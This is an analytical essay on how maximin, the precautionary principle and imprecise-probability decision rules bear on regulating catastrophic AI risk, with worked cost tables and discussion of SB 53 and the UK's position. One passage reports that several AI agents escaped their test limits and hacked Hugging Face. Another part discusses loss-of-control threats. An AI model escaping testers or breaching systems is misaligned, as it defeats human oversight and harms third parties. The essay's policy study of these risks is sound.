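Suppose a government must choose between letting companies build ever stronger models and stopping at today's. The worst outcome of carrying on is extinction, while stopping would at worst mean missing out on cures and economic growth. Maximin therefore favours stopping, whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a billion.

As a rule for everyday life, this is hopeless. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Its defenders therefore restrict it to special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls listed three in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Stephen Gardiner used them in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) to define when extreme precaution is reasonable:

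- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount heavily the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about anything they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters. Crossing the street doesn't meet the first condition because people have a fair idea of the odds.

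Stopping at today's AI clearly meets the third condition, since extinction is unacceptable. Whether it meets the first is more debatable. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels disagree widely about extinction, but forecasters have produced more usable figures for narrower harms such as epidemics, so the case for using maximin is weaker there.

Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree mainly about the second condition. The summary of the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control noted that people could keep enjoying the benefits of existing AI during a pause. Someone satisfied with those benefits will think the condition holds. A patient with an incurable disease may not, because the guaranteed minimum includes dying of it. If advanced AI could cure the disease, the patient will care a great deal about gains above the minimum.

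*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means acting as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Better forecasts could remove the need for a strict AI rule based on ambiguity aversion, but there might still be a case for one based on risk avoidance even if the probability of catastrophe were reliably estimated at 0.1%.

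### Does the principle oblige states to regulate AI?

Most advocates of precaution argue that governments *should* act. Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that international law already requires it. The argument of Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Many AI experts warn that AI could cause human extinction. They disagree about the probability, but they generally accept that it isn't zero.
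2. Extinction would be serious and irreversible damage.
3. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction against such a threat.
4. The principle belongs to general international law and applies beyond the environment.
5. It obliges states to act, and doesn't merely permit them to.
6. The right to life also obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
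7. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The courts in Druzin and colleagues' own examples required a risk to be plausible, not just to have a probability above zero. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the duty of precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2016, in a case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice held that lawmakers had to act once they knew of "serious scientific information" about possible risks. Druzin and colleagues describe a route to extinction in which a very capable system pursues a badly chosen goal and people can't stop it, but they illustrate it largely with thought experiments, such as a machine that turns everything into paper clips. Tests of actual models would support their argument better.

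The precautionary principle's status in general international law is contested, as its proponents acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and at least one specialist has argued that it applies only to the environment. In response, proponents cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a trade agreement on food safety, and the EU courts' extension of the principle to health and consumer protection. The trend probably favours a wider reading, but AI is still quite different from the subjects of those treaties.

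It matters whether the precautionary principle creates a duty to act or only a permission. If it only creates a permission, a state that restricts AI can still use it as a defense when another state complains that the restriction blocks trade. In a case about asbestos, WTO judges accepted that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton would surely meet that standard, but a government would still be free not to follow them.

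The human rights cases give the argument mixed support. The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorses precaution on environmental dangers. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania for failing to properly assess the risks of a gold-processing plant, even though the applicants couldn't prove it had made anyone ill. But the plant had already spilled cyanide into local rivers. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered the danger rising seas posed to people in the Torres Strait Islands over the next 10 to 15 years. It found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, although this would be less convincing if AI advanced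 too quickly for a late response to work.

Even if every premise holds, states can choose how to meet the duty, but they must at least assess the danger and have a legal framework for controlling it. In cases about dangerous industries, that framework has included licensing and supervision. SB 53 does not require licenses. Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice refused in 2010 to read such a reversal into a treaty about a river. Their rule would also be extremely strict, since nobody fully understands the models already on sale. The argument best supports a duty to assess the danger and cooperate on it, which the governments at Bletchley Park had already made a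 non-binding promise to do.

### When regulation is dangerous too

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong version is "paralyzing" because there are risks on every side, so it rules out regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Strict testing of new medicines keeps some dangerous drugs off the market, for example, but also delays some that would save lives.

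A pause in AI development could delay a system that would have helped stop a pandemic, or let a less careful developer build the dangerous system first. So if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to reject AI development, it is also enough reason to reject a pause.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be proportional to the threat, which for him involves two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle that recommends a measure not also recommend against it. If a weak knowledge condition rules out both a measure and its absence, one should adopt a more demanding condition. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

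If the knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible, every option fails, as Sunstein said. If it requires that a catastrophe be plausible, a pause by one country is still hard to justify, because developers elsewhere could plausibly carry on with fewer safeguards. A pause that all the leading countries could verify would do better. A disclosure law passes easily, since it is hard to describe how publishing a safety framework would cause a catastrophe. The most obvious way would be for a company to reveal something useful to attackers, and SB 53 allows developers to redact material for security reasons.

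Steel's requirements therefore favour measures that are unlikely to cause disasters of their own, and these tend to be mild. But the requirements don't settle what counts as plausible. For example, an analyst will find a one-country pause consistent only if they dismiss the danger of a foreign rival.

Sunstein supported a limited form of precaution, an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For these risks, he thought, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", and regulators need less evidence that the harm is probable. He thought they should still choose the least costly means of achieving their goals and check that the precautions don't carry catastrophic risks themselves.

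Both sides of the AI debate cite Sunstein. The law professor John McGinnis used Sunstein's criticism of strong precaution to argue that governments should postpone regulating AI for existential risk, because the benefits are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for this kind of danger. He did, but the exception applies only if nobody can assign a probability. Hundreds of researchers have assigned one, so the main question is whether their estimates are good enough to use. Someone who trusts a range of, say, 0.1% to 10% can work with that range and doesn't need the exception.

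### Tiny probabilities and the Pfizer test

Rules that give great weight to enormous harms are vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, where the size of a threat makes up for its improbability. If the victim thinks the threat has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, the mugger can threaten to kill a quadrillion people, and the expected loss is 1,000 lives. However small a probability the victim assigns, the mugger can threaten enough people to make up for it. Maximin is even more vulnerable because it ignores how unlikely the threat is.

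One defence is a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which decision-makers ignore a risk. American food regulators, for example, have treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as too low to matter for certain substances. Such a threshold lets decision-makers dismiss the threat from Pascal's mugger, but the result can depend on how they divide up a danger. If an AI system could cause a disaster in 10,000 separate ways, each with a probability of one in two million, every one would fall below a one-in-a-million threshold, but together they would come to about 0.5%. Analysts therefore have to add up the probabilities before they apply the threshold.

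Officials can apply a threshold without agreeing on an exact probability, because they need only decide whether the risk is above or below it. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is thousands of times higher than one in a million. Someone who dismissed AI catastrophe on *de minimis* grounds would need to be far more confident that it won't happen than the typical sceptic in the surveys.

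The other defence is a plausibility filter, which excludes harms that are merely possible. In 2005, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science included one in its definition of the precautionary principle, which covers harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Officials can apply this test without any figures, and the mugger's threat fails it. But the filter only determines which dangers to consider. A large asteroid impact passes easily, and a maximin rule would then give it the same weight as a danger a million times more probable.

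European judges have had to apply this kind of filter in real disputes. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that makes animals grow faster, as an additive in animal feed. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, which might stop related medicines from working. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm.

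On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance held that regulators don't need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". *Precautionary Principle*, a comment in the German Law Journal, quotes the passage. But regulators can't base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must assess the risk before they act, and the available science must adequately support the concern. The court allowed the Council to depart from its committee's advice because the Council had given scientific reasons for doing so. It rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

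In *Pfizer*, the court described the purpose of a risk assessment as judging "the degree of probability" of harm as well as its seriousness, although the case is sometimes taken as proof that precaution can do without probabilities. The court didn't ask for a number and accepted that a complete assessment may be impossible, but it expected officials to try. The Government Office for Science made part of such an attempt in Annex A, which sets out three routes to disaster and reports how the office's experts regarded them.

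The *Pfizer* test doesn't bind California, and EU judges have not applied it to a catastrophe from AI. If they did, the statement that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat would not meet the test by itself, because it is equally true of a purely hypothetical risk. Evidence from incidents might come closer. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September from the chair of the Commons science committee, says that several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The incident was far from causing extinction, but an AI system's ability to get around the people testing it is no longer conjecture.

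### Rules that leave the catastrophe possible

Maximin gives an awkward result for most actual AI laws. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. A disclosure law costs $100 million and would prevent the catastrophe only if the published information exposed the danger in time. A pause costs $2 trillion in lost benefits and, we assume for now, removes the danger completely.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous, and disclosure would expose it | AI is dangerous, and disclosure wouldn't help |
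|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | $0 | $50 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Disclosure law | $100 million | $100 million | $50 trillion + $100 million |
| Pause | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |

Maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are in the last column, and selects the pause. It also ranks the disclosure law below doing nothing, because the law's worst outcome is the same catastrophe plus the cost of the paperwork. The $50 trillion that the law would save in the middle column makes no difference. If a developer in another country could ignore the pause and cause the catastrophe anyway, the worst outcome under the pause would be a loss of $52 trillion, and maximin would recommend having no rules.

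A defender of worst-case reasoning could reply that the rule should rank options by how likely each makes the catastrophe, which doesn't require numerical probabilities. Most people would agree that a disclosure law makes a disaster a little less likely, even if they can't say by how much. This ranking would put the law ahead of doing nothing, but it would also put a successful pause ahead of the law, however small the extra safety and however large the extra cost.

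The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that a rule of this sort is incoherent. He took the precautionary principle to mean that an option less likely to end in a fatal outcome is always better, and showed that this conflicts with other conditions on rational choice. One condition is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for a slight worsening of an option's ordinary prospects. The strict rule allows no exact balance, because any reduction outweighs any ordinary loss.

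*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects three of Peterson's premises, including this one. Some values may have no common scale, and a person who won't weigh human extinction against ordinary benefits needn't accept that some amount of those benefits exactly balances a small change in the probability of extinction. The paper also argues that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough and disputes his definition of the principle. These objections may save the principle from contradiction, but they don't make it wise to pay trillions for a tiny gain in safety. A government that wants to avoid doing so has to take costs into account, as the Rio Declaration does with "cost-effective".

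### "Humans must always retain control"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was much firmer than Sunak had been, telling a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes the urgency to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement.

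Burnham based the warning on a letter from the directors of the government's AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also reported "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

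British officials in 2023 lacked the evidence to dismiss a threat, while the directors in 2026 lacked evidence that the protections would work. The directors still gave no probability, and their "could" is no stronger than before, but they did state how sure they were.

Burnham's principle can be read as a conclusion from weighing risks or as a fixed constraint, a limit that applies before anyone compares benefits and harms. Most people treat a ban on torture as a constraint, and don't reopen the question whenever torture might be useful. The words "always" and "a line in the sand" suggest a constraint. So does Burnham's argument that elected governments must shape AI's future, because it would hold even if AI were harmless. Druzin and colleagues consider a case in which people lose control of a system that goes on improving their lives, and judge it far from ideal but not catastrophic. Maximin,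 applied to human welfare alone, would give little reason to rule out this outcome, but Burnham's principle would forbid it.

However, his reasons for acting now are precautionary. He cited a serious harm that he believed, but was not certain, could happen, and the danger of reaching a tipping point before governments agree on safeguards. He also said that it was not "all doom" and wanted to keep AI's benefits for medicine, jobs and growth, which suggests that he was weighing the risks against the benefits.

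The proposed measures are milder than either reading would suggest. Burnham called for international agreement that people should be able to detect and correct AI systems that go wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should serve the public good. He offered the AI Security Institute's help with testing and *asked* companies to be open. The budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In October the institute had written in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

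Taken literally, the constraint and the letter together would require a halt. If people must always keep control, and nobody has reliable evidence that the safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, then developers shouldn't build those systems until someone has that evidence. Burnham didn't draw that conclusion, which would have required him to put the burden of proof on developers. Participants at Bletchley Park had discussed that idea and left it for later.

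A constraint would not let Burnham avoid probabilities for long either. No engineer can guarantee that a complex system will stay under control, so a regulator would have to decide whether 99% or 99.9999% confidence is enough. His statement is best understood as a constraint he wants governments to adopt, with a precautionary argument for adopting it soon.

### How far the official measures fit

The loss-of-control roundtable in 2023 came closest to maximin. Its summary described an extreme outcome, included an admission of ignorance, and then mentioned a pause, though only as a possibility. The point about enjoying existing benefits resembles Gardiner's second condition. The summary also included the worry that "bad actors" might get round restrictions, in which case a pause would no longer remove the worst outcome. No government at the summit adopted a pause.

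The main British paper fits a weak precautionary rule. It called for research into the risks "regardless of likelihood", which sets almost no knowledge condition, but this did little harm because research was such a cheap remedy. A government can afford a small research grant for even a far-fetched threat, though it would soon stop if it had to fund research into every one. The sentence about uncertainty in Annex A isn't a rule because it proposes no remedy.

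The Bletchley Declaration's wording is weaker than Rio's, but it leads to about the same results as a cautious reading of Rio. A government could regard shared research and better testing as the cost-effective measures available in 2023. That view would be harder to defend now, after the July incident and the institute's letter, because Rio's rule against delay applies each time a new cost-effective measure becomes available.

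SB 53 fits Steel's requirements well. It is cheap, large developers already did most of what it mandates, and it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself. It doesn't provide the large margin of safety that Sunstein recommended, since a company can release any model as long as it follows its own published framework. Even a mild precautionary rule would also have given the Legislature good reason to keep the early warnings that were among its final cuts, since they would have cost companies little.

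## Choosing when experts give different probabilities

Officials can apply maximin and the precautionary principle without naming a probability, but both leave out what forecasters do know. One forecaster may put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and another at 3%, yet both reject figures as low as one in a billion or as high as nine in ten. Officials can use that information by working with a probability range, the set of probabilities that informed people defend, instead of a single figure. Economists and philosophers have proposed several decision rules for ranges, and these rules can lead to very different measures from the same facts.

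### Two camps and four options

In this invented example, an AI catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion. Sceptical experts put its probability at 0.2%, and worried experts put it at 10%. The government can do nothing, make developers report on their safety work, impose binding safety standards, or pause development. The two groups agree on what each measure would cost and how far it would cut the risk, so they disagree only about the probability.

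| Option | Cost | Cut in the risk | Expected loss (sceptics) | Expected loss (worried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | None | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Reporting rule | $0.1 billion | A tenth | $1.9 billion | $90.1 billion |
| Binding standards | $10 billion | Half | $11 billion | $60 billion |
| Pause | $200 billion | Nine tenths | $200.2 billion | $210 billion |

The worried camp, for instance, thinks the reporting rule would leave a 9% chance of catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $90 billion, or $90.1 billion including the cost of the rule.

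Both camps prefer reporting to no rule and think a pause is by far the worst option. They disagree about standards, which the worried camp likes best and the sceptics consider a waste of about $9 billion. Six decision rules give three different answers.

| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Least worst-case expected loss | Find each option's highest expected loss across the range, and choose the option for which it is lowest | Standards |
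| Minimax regret | Find how far each option could fall short of the best one, and choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall | Standards |
| Unanimity | Adopt only what every camp prefers to no rule | Reporting |
| Arithmetic mean | Minimise expected loss at the average probability, 5.1% | Standards |
| Geometric mean | Minimise expected loss at the geometric mean, 1.4% | Reporting |
| Maximin over outcomes | Ignore the probabilities and compare the worst outcomes | No rule |

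Minimax regret picks the option whose worst possible mistake costs least. If the sceptics are right, the government should choose reporting, and choosing standards instead would cost it $9.1 billion more. If the worried camp is right, it should choose standards, and choosing reporting instead would cost it $30.1 billion more. The rule therefore selects standards.

Under maximin, the best choice is to have no rule because, unlike in the earlier example, even a pause leaves a tenth of the risk. Every option could still end in a $1,000 billion loss, so the cheapest one has the best worst case.

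### Break-even probabilities

A measure's break-even probability is the probability of harm at which its expected benefit equals its cost. Standards halve the risk of a $1,000 billion loss, so their expected benefit is $500 billion multiplied by the probability of harm. They cost $10 billion, so they break even at 2%. The same calculation gives 0.1% for reporting and about 22% for a pause.

With these figures, officials need only decide which side of a threshold the probability falls on. Both camps' estimates are between 0.1% and 22%, so the only question left is whether the probability exceeds 2%. A panel that couldn't agree on an estimate might still agree on the answer to that.

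A measure can be better than no rule without being the best choice. At a probability of 2.2%, standards have an expected loss of $21 billion, which is less than the $22 billion with no rule but more than the $19.9 billion with reporting. Standards become the best option only above about 2.5%, and a pause only above 47.5%. An official who compares each measure with doing nothing, rather than with the next cheapest measure, will sometimes adopt a rule that is too strict.

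### Who gets into the range

Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss makes the decision depend entirely on the most worried expert. If one expert who puts the probability at 50% is added, the worst-case expected loss becomes $260 billion for standards and $250 billion for a pause, so the choice switches to a pause however many sceptics there are. Requiring unanimity has the opposite weakness, because one expert who puts the probability at 0.05% can block even the reporting rule.

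Minimax regret is less sensitive to adding one expert. If the new expert puts the probability at 50%, the largest regret from standards is still only $10 billion, and standards remain the choice. Minimax regret would favor a pause only if someone in the range put the probability above about 97%, as Roman Yampolskiy might.

However, adding an option can change the rule's choice even if the rule doesn't choose the new option. Suppose the worried camp's estimate were 4%. The rule would then choose reporting, whose worst regret is $6.1 billion, against $9.1 billion for standards. Now add licensing, which would cost $16 billion and cut the risk by 85%. At 4% licensing beats every other option, which raises the worst regret from reporting to $14.1 billion. Licensing itself has a worst regret of $14.4 billion, because it would waste a lot of money if the sceptics were right. The rule therefore switches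 to standards, whose worst regret is still $9.1 billion, so a lobbyist who wanted standards could help bring them about by proposing licensing.

Officials who say only that a catastrophe can't be ruled out are, in effect, giving a range from 0% to 100%. With that range, minimizing worst-case expected loss and minimax regret both lead to a pause. Unanimity supports no regulation, not even required reporting, which would waste money if the probability were zero. The British phrase of 2023 could therefore justify either a pause or no regulation, depending on the decision rule.

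Evidence can't narrow a range of probabilities that includes every view from 0% to 100%, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. People who start out certain that something will or won't happen stay certain whatever they learn, so the range still runs from 0% to 100% afterwards. A usable range has to leave out some opinions, and somebody has to decide which ones.

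### Where the rules come from

Theorists often picture a range of probabilities as a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. The committee can stand for a panel of experts or for one undecided person. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an individual can be conflicted in the same way a group can.

Much of this work started with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. But both choices make sense to someone who fears the worst mixture, since the chances of red (one in three) and "not red" (two in three) are known.

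Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 what such a person must be doing. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all the options consistently. Two are distinctive:

- **Uncertainty aversion.** Someone who finds two uncertain options equally good never thinks a mixture of them is worse, because the mixture hedges.
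- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. Ordinary expected-value theory demands this for mixing with anything, whether sure or not.

The theorem gives the worst-case rule a respectable foundation, but it doesn't oblige a government to be averse to uncertainty.

The later paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) is more useful to governments, which must justify their choices to people who disagree. It defines two kinds of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, so it must be at least as good as the alternative at every probability in the set. A choice is subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. In the worked example, a minister could prove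 to both camps that reporting beats no rule. She couldn't prove to the sceptics that standards beat no rule, but they couldn't prove her wrong either.

To get from objective rationality to the worst-case rule, they add a condition called Caution. Unless someone can prove that an uncertain option is better than a certain one, the decision-maker takes the certain one. They accept that the condition is demanding and that many people find the resulting rule extreme. One remedy they mention is to apply the rule to only part of the range, but officials would then have to justify the part they chose.

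Levi's own rule is more permissive. It admits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. In the example, it excludes having no AI rule, which is best only below 0.1%, and a pause, which is best only above 47.5%. Reporting and standards both remain admissible, so the government needs some further reason to choose between them.

A looser test, called maximality, eliminates an option only if a single rival beats it at every probability. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a numerical example to compare the two tests with the worst-case rule. The two tests can give different results for compromises. Suppose inspections would cost $5 billion and cut the risk by a quarter. They are not the best option at any probability, so Levi's rule rejects them. But the sceptics prefer inspections to standards, and the worried camp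 prefers them to reporting, so they pass the looser test. Levi's rule therefore excludes the kind of compromise that legislators often settle on.

The unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley. Under the "inertia assumption" in his *Knightian Decision Theory*, people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. When they hold a range of probabilities, they prefer an alternative only if it is better at every probability in the range. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting point. If standards were already law, the worried camp would veto replacing them with reporting. A government that presumed models dangerous until their developers proved them safe would change the status quo in this way without changing anyone's probabilities.

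### Choices that come one after another

Critics say that people who use these rules can defeat their own plans. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives several examples, including one that uses Ellsberg's urn. A cautious gambler can bet on "blue or yellow" or on "red or yellow" for a chance to win $10. She prefers "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three.

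Now suppose that after the draw someone will tell her whether the marble is yellow and, if it isn't, let her choose again between blue and red. Once she knows it isn't yellow, the chance of red is at least one in three, but the chance of blue could be zero, so she switches to red. She wins anyway if the marble is yellow, so she has ended up with a bet on "red or yellow", which she rejected at the start. If she foresees this, she'll refuse the information even though it is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find such behaviour absurd.

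In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the gambler isn't averse to information. She would welcome it if she could bind herself to stay with blue, so she is avoiding the freedom to change her mind. On this view, she faces a reasonable trade-off between learning and commitment. Governments can commit themselves, for example by writing a threshold into a statute, though their successors can repeal it.

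Adam Elga raised a related problem in 2010. Someone with no idea how a coin is biased is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who accepts both is sure to gain $5, but someone who accepts a bet only if it beats declining at every probability of heads will refuse both and gain nothing. A legislature that votes on bills separately could make the same mistake by rejecting two measures that each look wasteful to one camp, even though both camps would accept the pair.

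Elga concluded that people should have exact probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers pointed out that some rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded the point in a correction. Others think that merely permitting the refusal is not a serious fault in a rule. The practical lesson for lawmaking is to judge a package of measures as a whole.

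### Putting a price on what agencies can't measure

American federal agencies use a form of break-even analysis when they can't quantify a benefit. Executive orders generally require them to estimate a regulation's costs and benefits and show that the benefits justify the costs. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends asking how high the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the costs. He had recently spent three years running the White House office that reviews such regulations.

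One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and could price only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. It went ahead because of the benefits it couldn't price. Many of the people hit by reversing vehicles were very young children, some of them run over by their own parents, and the cameras would also make parking easier. The break-even question is whether these unpriced benefits are worth the remaining $200 million or so.

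Sunstein suggests three ways an agency can avoid guessing whether a rule is worthwhile. It may be able to set an upper or lower bound on the benefit. It may find a comparable case with an accepted value, such as the roughly $9 million that agencies then used for each death a rule was expected to prevent. If it can do neither, it can spell out what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile, which Sunstein calls "conditional justification".

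Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that break-even analysis works well for catastrophes. In *Breaking Bad* (2014), he points out that agencies use it when they know too little to give an estimate, and asks why their bounds should be any more reliable. He lists disasters that officials failed to take seriously enough beforehand, including terrorists flying airliners into buildings and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as zero.

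He also warns against asking only whether the harm will *probably* exceed the break-even point. Suppose that three quarters of the experts in the worked example are sceptics and one quarter are worried. The median expert puts the probability at 0.2%, well below the 2% at which standards become worthwhile. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is 2.65%, and standards are the best option. A government that followed the median would ignore the worried minority, whose estimates raise the average above the break-even point.

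### Would SB 53 pay for itself?

California's SB 53 is a good candidate for break-even analysis because there is no agreement on its benefits. Its costs are also unclear. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis omits developers' costs and lists several of the state's costs as "unknown but potentially significant".

Suppose ten large developers each spend $5 million a year to comply with SB 53, which is five times the maximum penalty for a single violation and comes to $50 million a year in total. If the law prevented only the smallest property disasters it covers, with $1 billion of damage each, it would have to prevent one every 20 years to pay for itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by the end of 2050, or roughly one every 25 years if the danger is steady. So if every such event did only $1 billion of damage, SB 53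 wouldn't be worth $50 million a year even if it stopped them all.

The calculation is quite different for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $9 million a life, the loss would be $900 billion, so SB 53 would break even if it cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.0056 percentage points, or about one in 18,000. The institute's specialists in biology and biosecurity thought that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to that chance. Someone who accepts their estimate need only believe that the law would remove about a two-hundredth of the added danger. Someone who thinks the added danger is a hundred times smaller would have to believe that the law would remove nearly half of it, which is a lot to expect from published safety plans.

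SB 53 therefore covers its cost mainly by reducing the risk of disasters far larger than the ones in its definition. This would hold even if the invented cost were fairly far off. If the law cost $500 million a year, it would have to remove about 5% of the risk the specialists estimated to break even.

Since large developers already do most of what the law requires, the extra cost may be much lower than $50 million. But the benefit is also smaller, because the law then helps only by stopping companies from abandoning or weakening their frameworks later.

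The law could also do harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. They thought such frequent reports unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. If a theft helped someone attack a developer, the law would have raised the risk it was supposed to lower, and no break-even probability could justify it. The calculation should include this possible harm, though it seems unlikely to outweigh the benefits, because the summaries are confidential and the law tells the state to limit access to them.

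### Does every choice reveal a probability?

If Ramsey and Savage were right, officials who refuse to give a probability still reveal one through their choices. In the worked example, a government that minimises expected loss must think the probability is between 0.1% and about 2.5% if it chooses reporting, and between about 2.5% and 47.5% if it chooses standards. Sunstein similarly suggests that people do some sort of implicit break-even analysis even in ordinary life. On this view, officials might as well state the number they are using so that others can check it.

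This inference assumes that the government minimises expected loss. A cabinet that acts only when its members are unanimous would choose reporting even if half of them put the probability at 10%. Ellsberg's gamblers are a stronger counterexample, because no set of exact probabilities fits their choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the gamblers are misapplying a sensible habit. People learn to be wary of bets on unknown odds because whoever offers them may have rigged them, and they stay wary in an experiment where nobody could have rigged anything. This explanation may well be right about Ellsberg's experiment, but it gives little reason to dismiss such wariness in AI policy, where companies and campaigners do have reasons to shape the evidence.

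Philosophers also distinguish being undecided from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two options should choose one if it improves slightly. A minister who can't decide between standards and reporting may still be undecided after the standards become $100 million cheaper, which suggests that she isn't relying on an exact probability that makes the two options equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan has argued that people who adopt an exact probability without enough evidence for it fail to give the evidence its due.

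Even when a government minimises expected loss, an observer can rarely infer from its actions what probability it assigns to catastrophe, because those actions also depend on how well it thinks the measure will work. If officials expect the reporting rule to cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the rule's break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. Officials may also value lives differently than the observer assumes, or want the rule for another purpose, such as public trust.

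Revealed probabilities are more useful for testing whether a government is consistent. If ministers say they accept that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, then reject standards whose benefits would cover their costs at 2%, they should explain which of the other figures in the cost-benefit calculation they doubt.

### Agreeing on the measure without agreeing on the odds

In the 1990s Sunstein coined the phrase "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. People may want to protect an endangered species for its beauty, its usefulness to medicine, or its own sake, and they can pass a law without agreeing on the reason. People can also agree on a general principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about which speech it protects.

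The Bletchley Declaration has both features, since it leaves "catastrophic" harm undefined and names specific steps such as shared research. A government that put the risk at 0.2% and one that put it at 10% could both sign, because research and talks cost little enough to be worthwhile at either figure. Arguing about the probability first could have prevented the agreement. But the Declaration doesn't help them decide on more expensive measures. If someone proposed standards that were worthwhile only above a 2% risk, the two governments' disagreement would matter again, and each could cite the Declaration.

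Like the signatories, supporters of SB 53 had different reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than 50 of them, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, a council of ironworkers, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. Nothing suggests that they agree on the odds of catastrophe.

### Did governments adopt what every camp could accept?

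These cases suggest the hypothesis that governments adopted the measures nearly every camp could accept. If so, support would shrink as duties grow, and legislators would remove whatever the remaining opponents dislike most.

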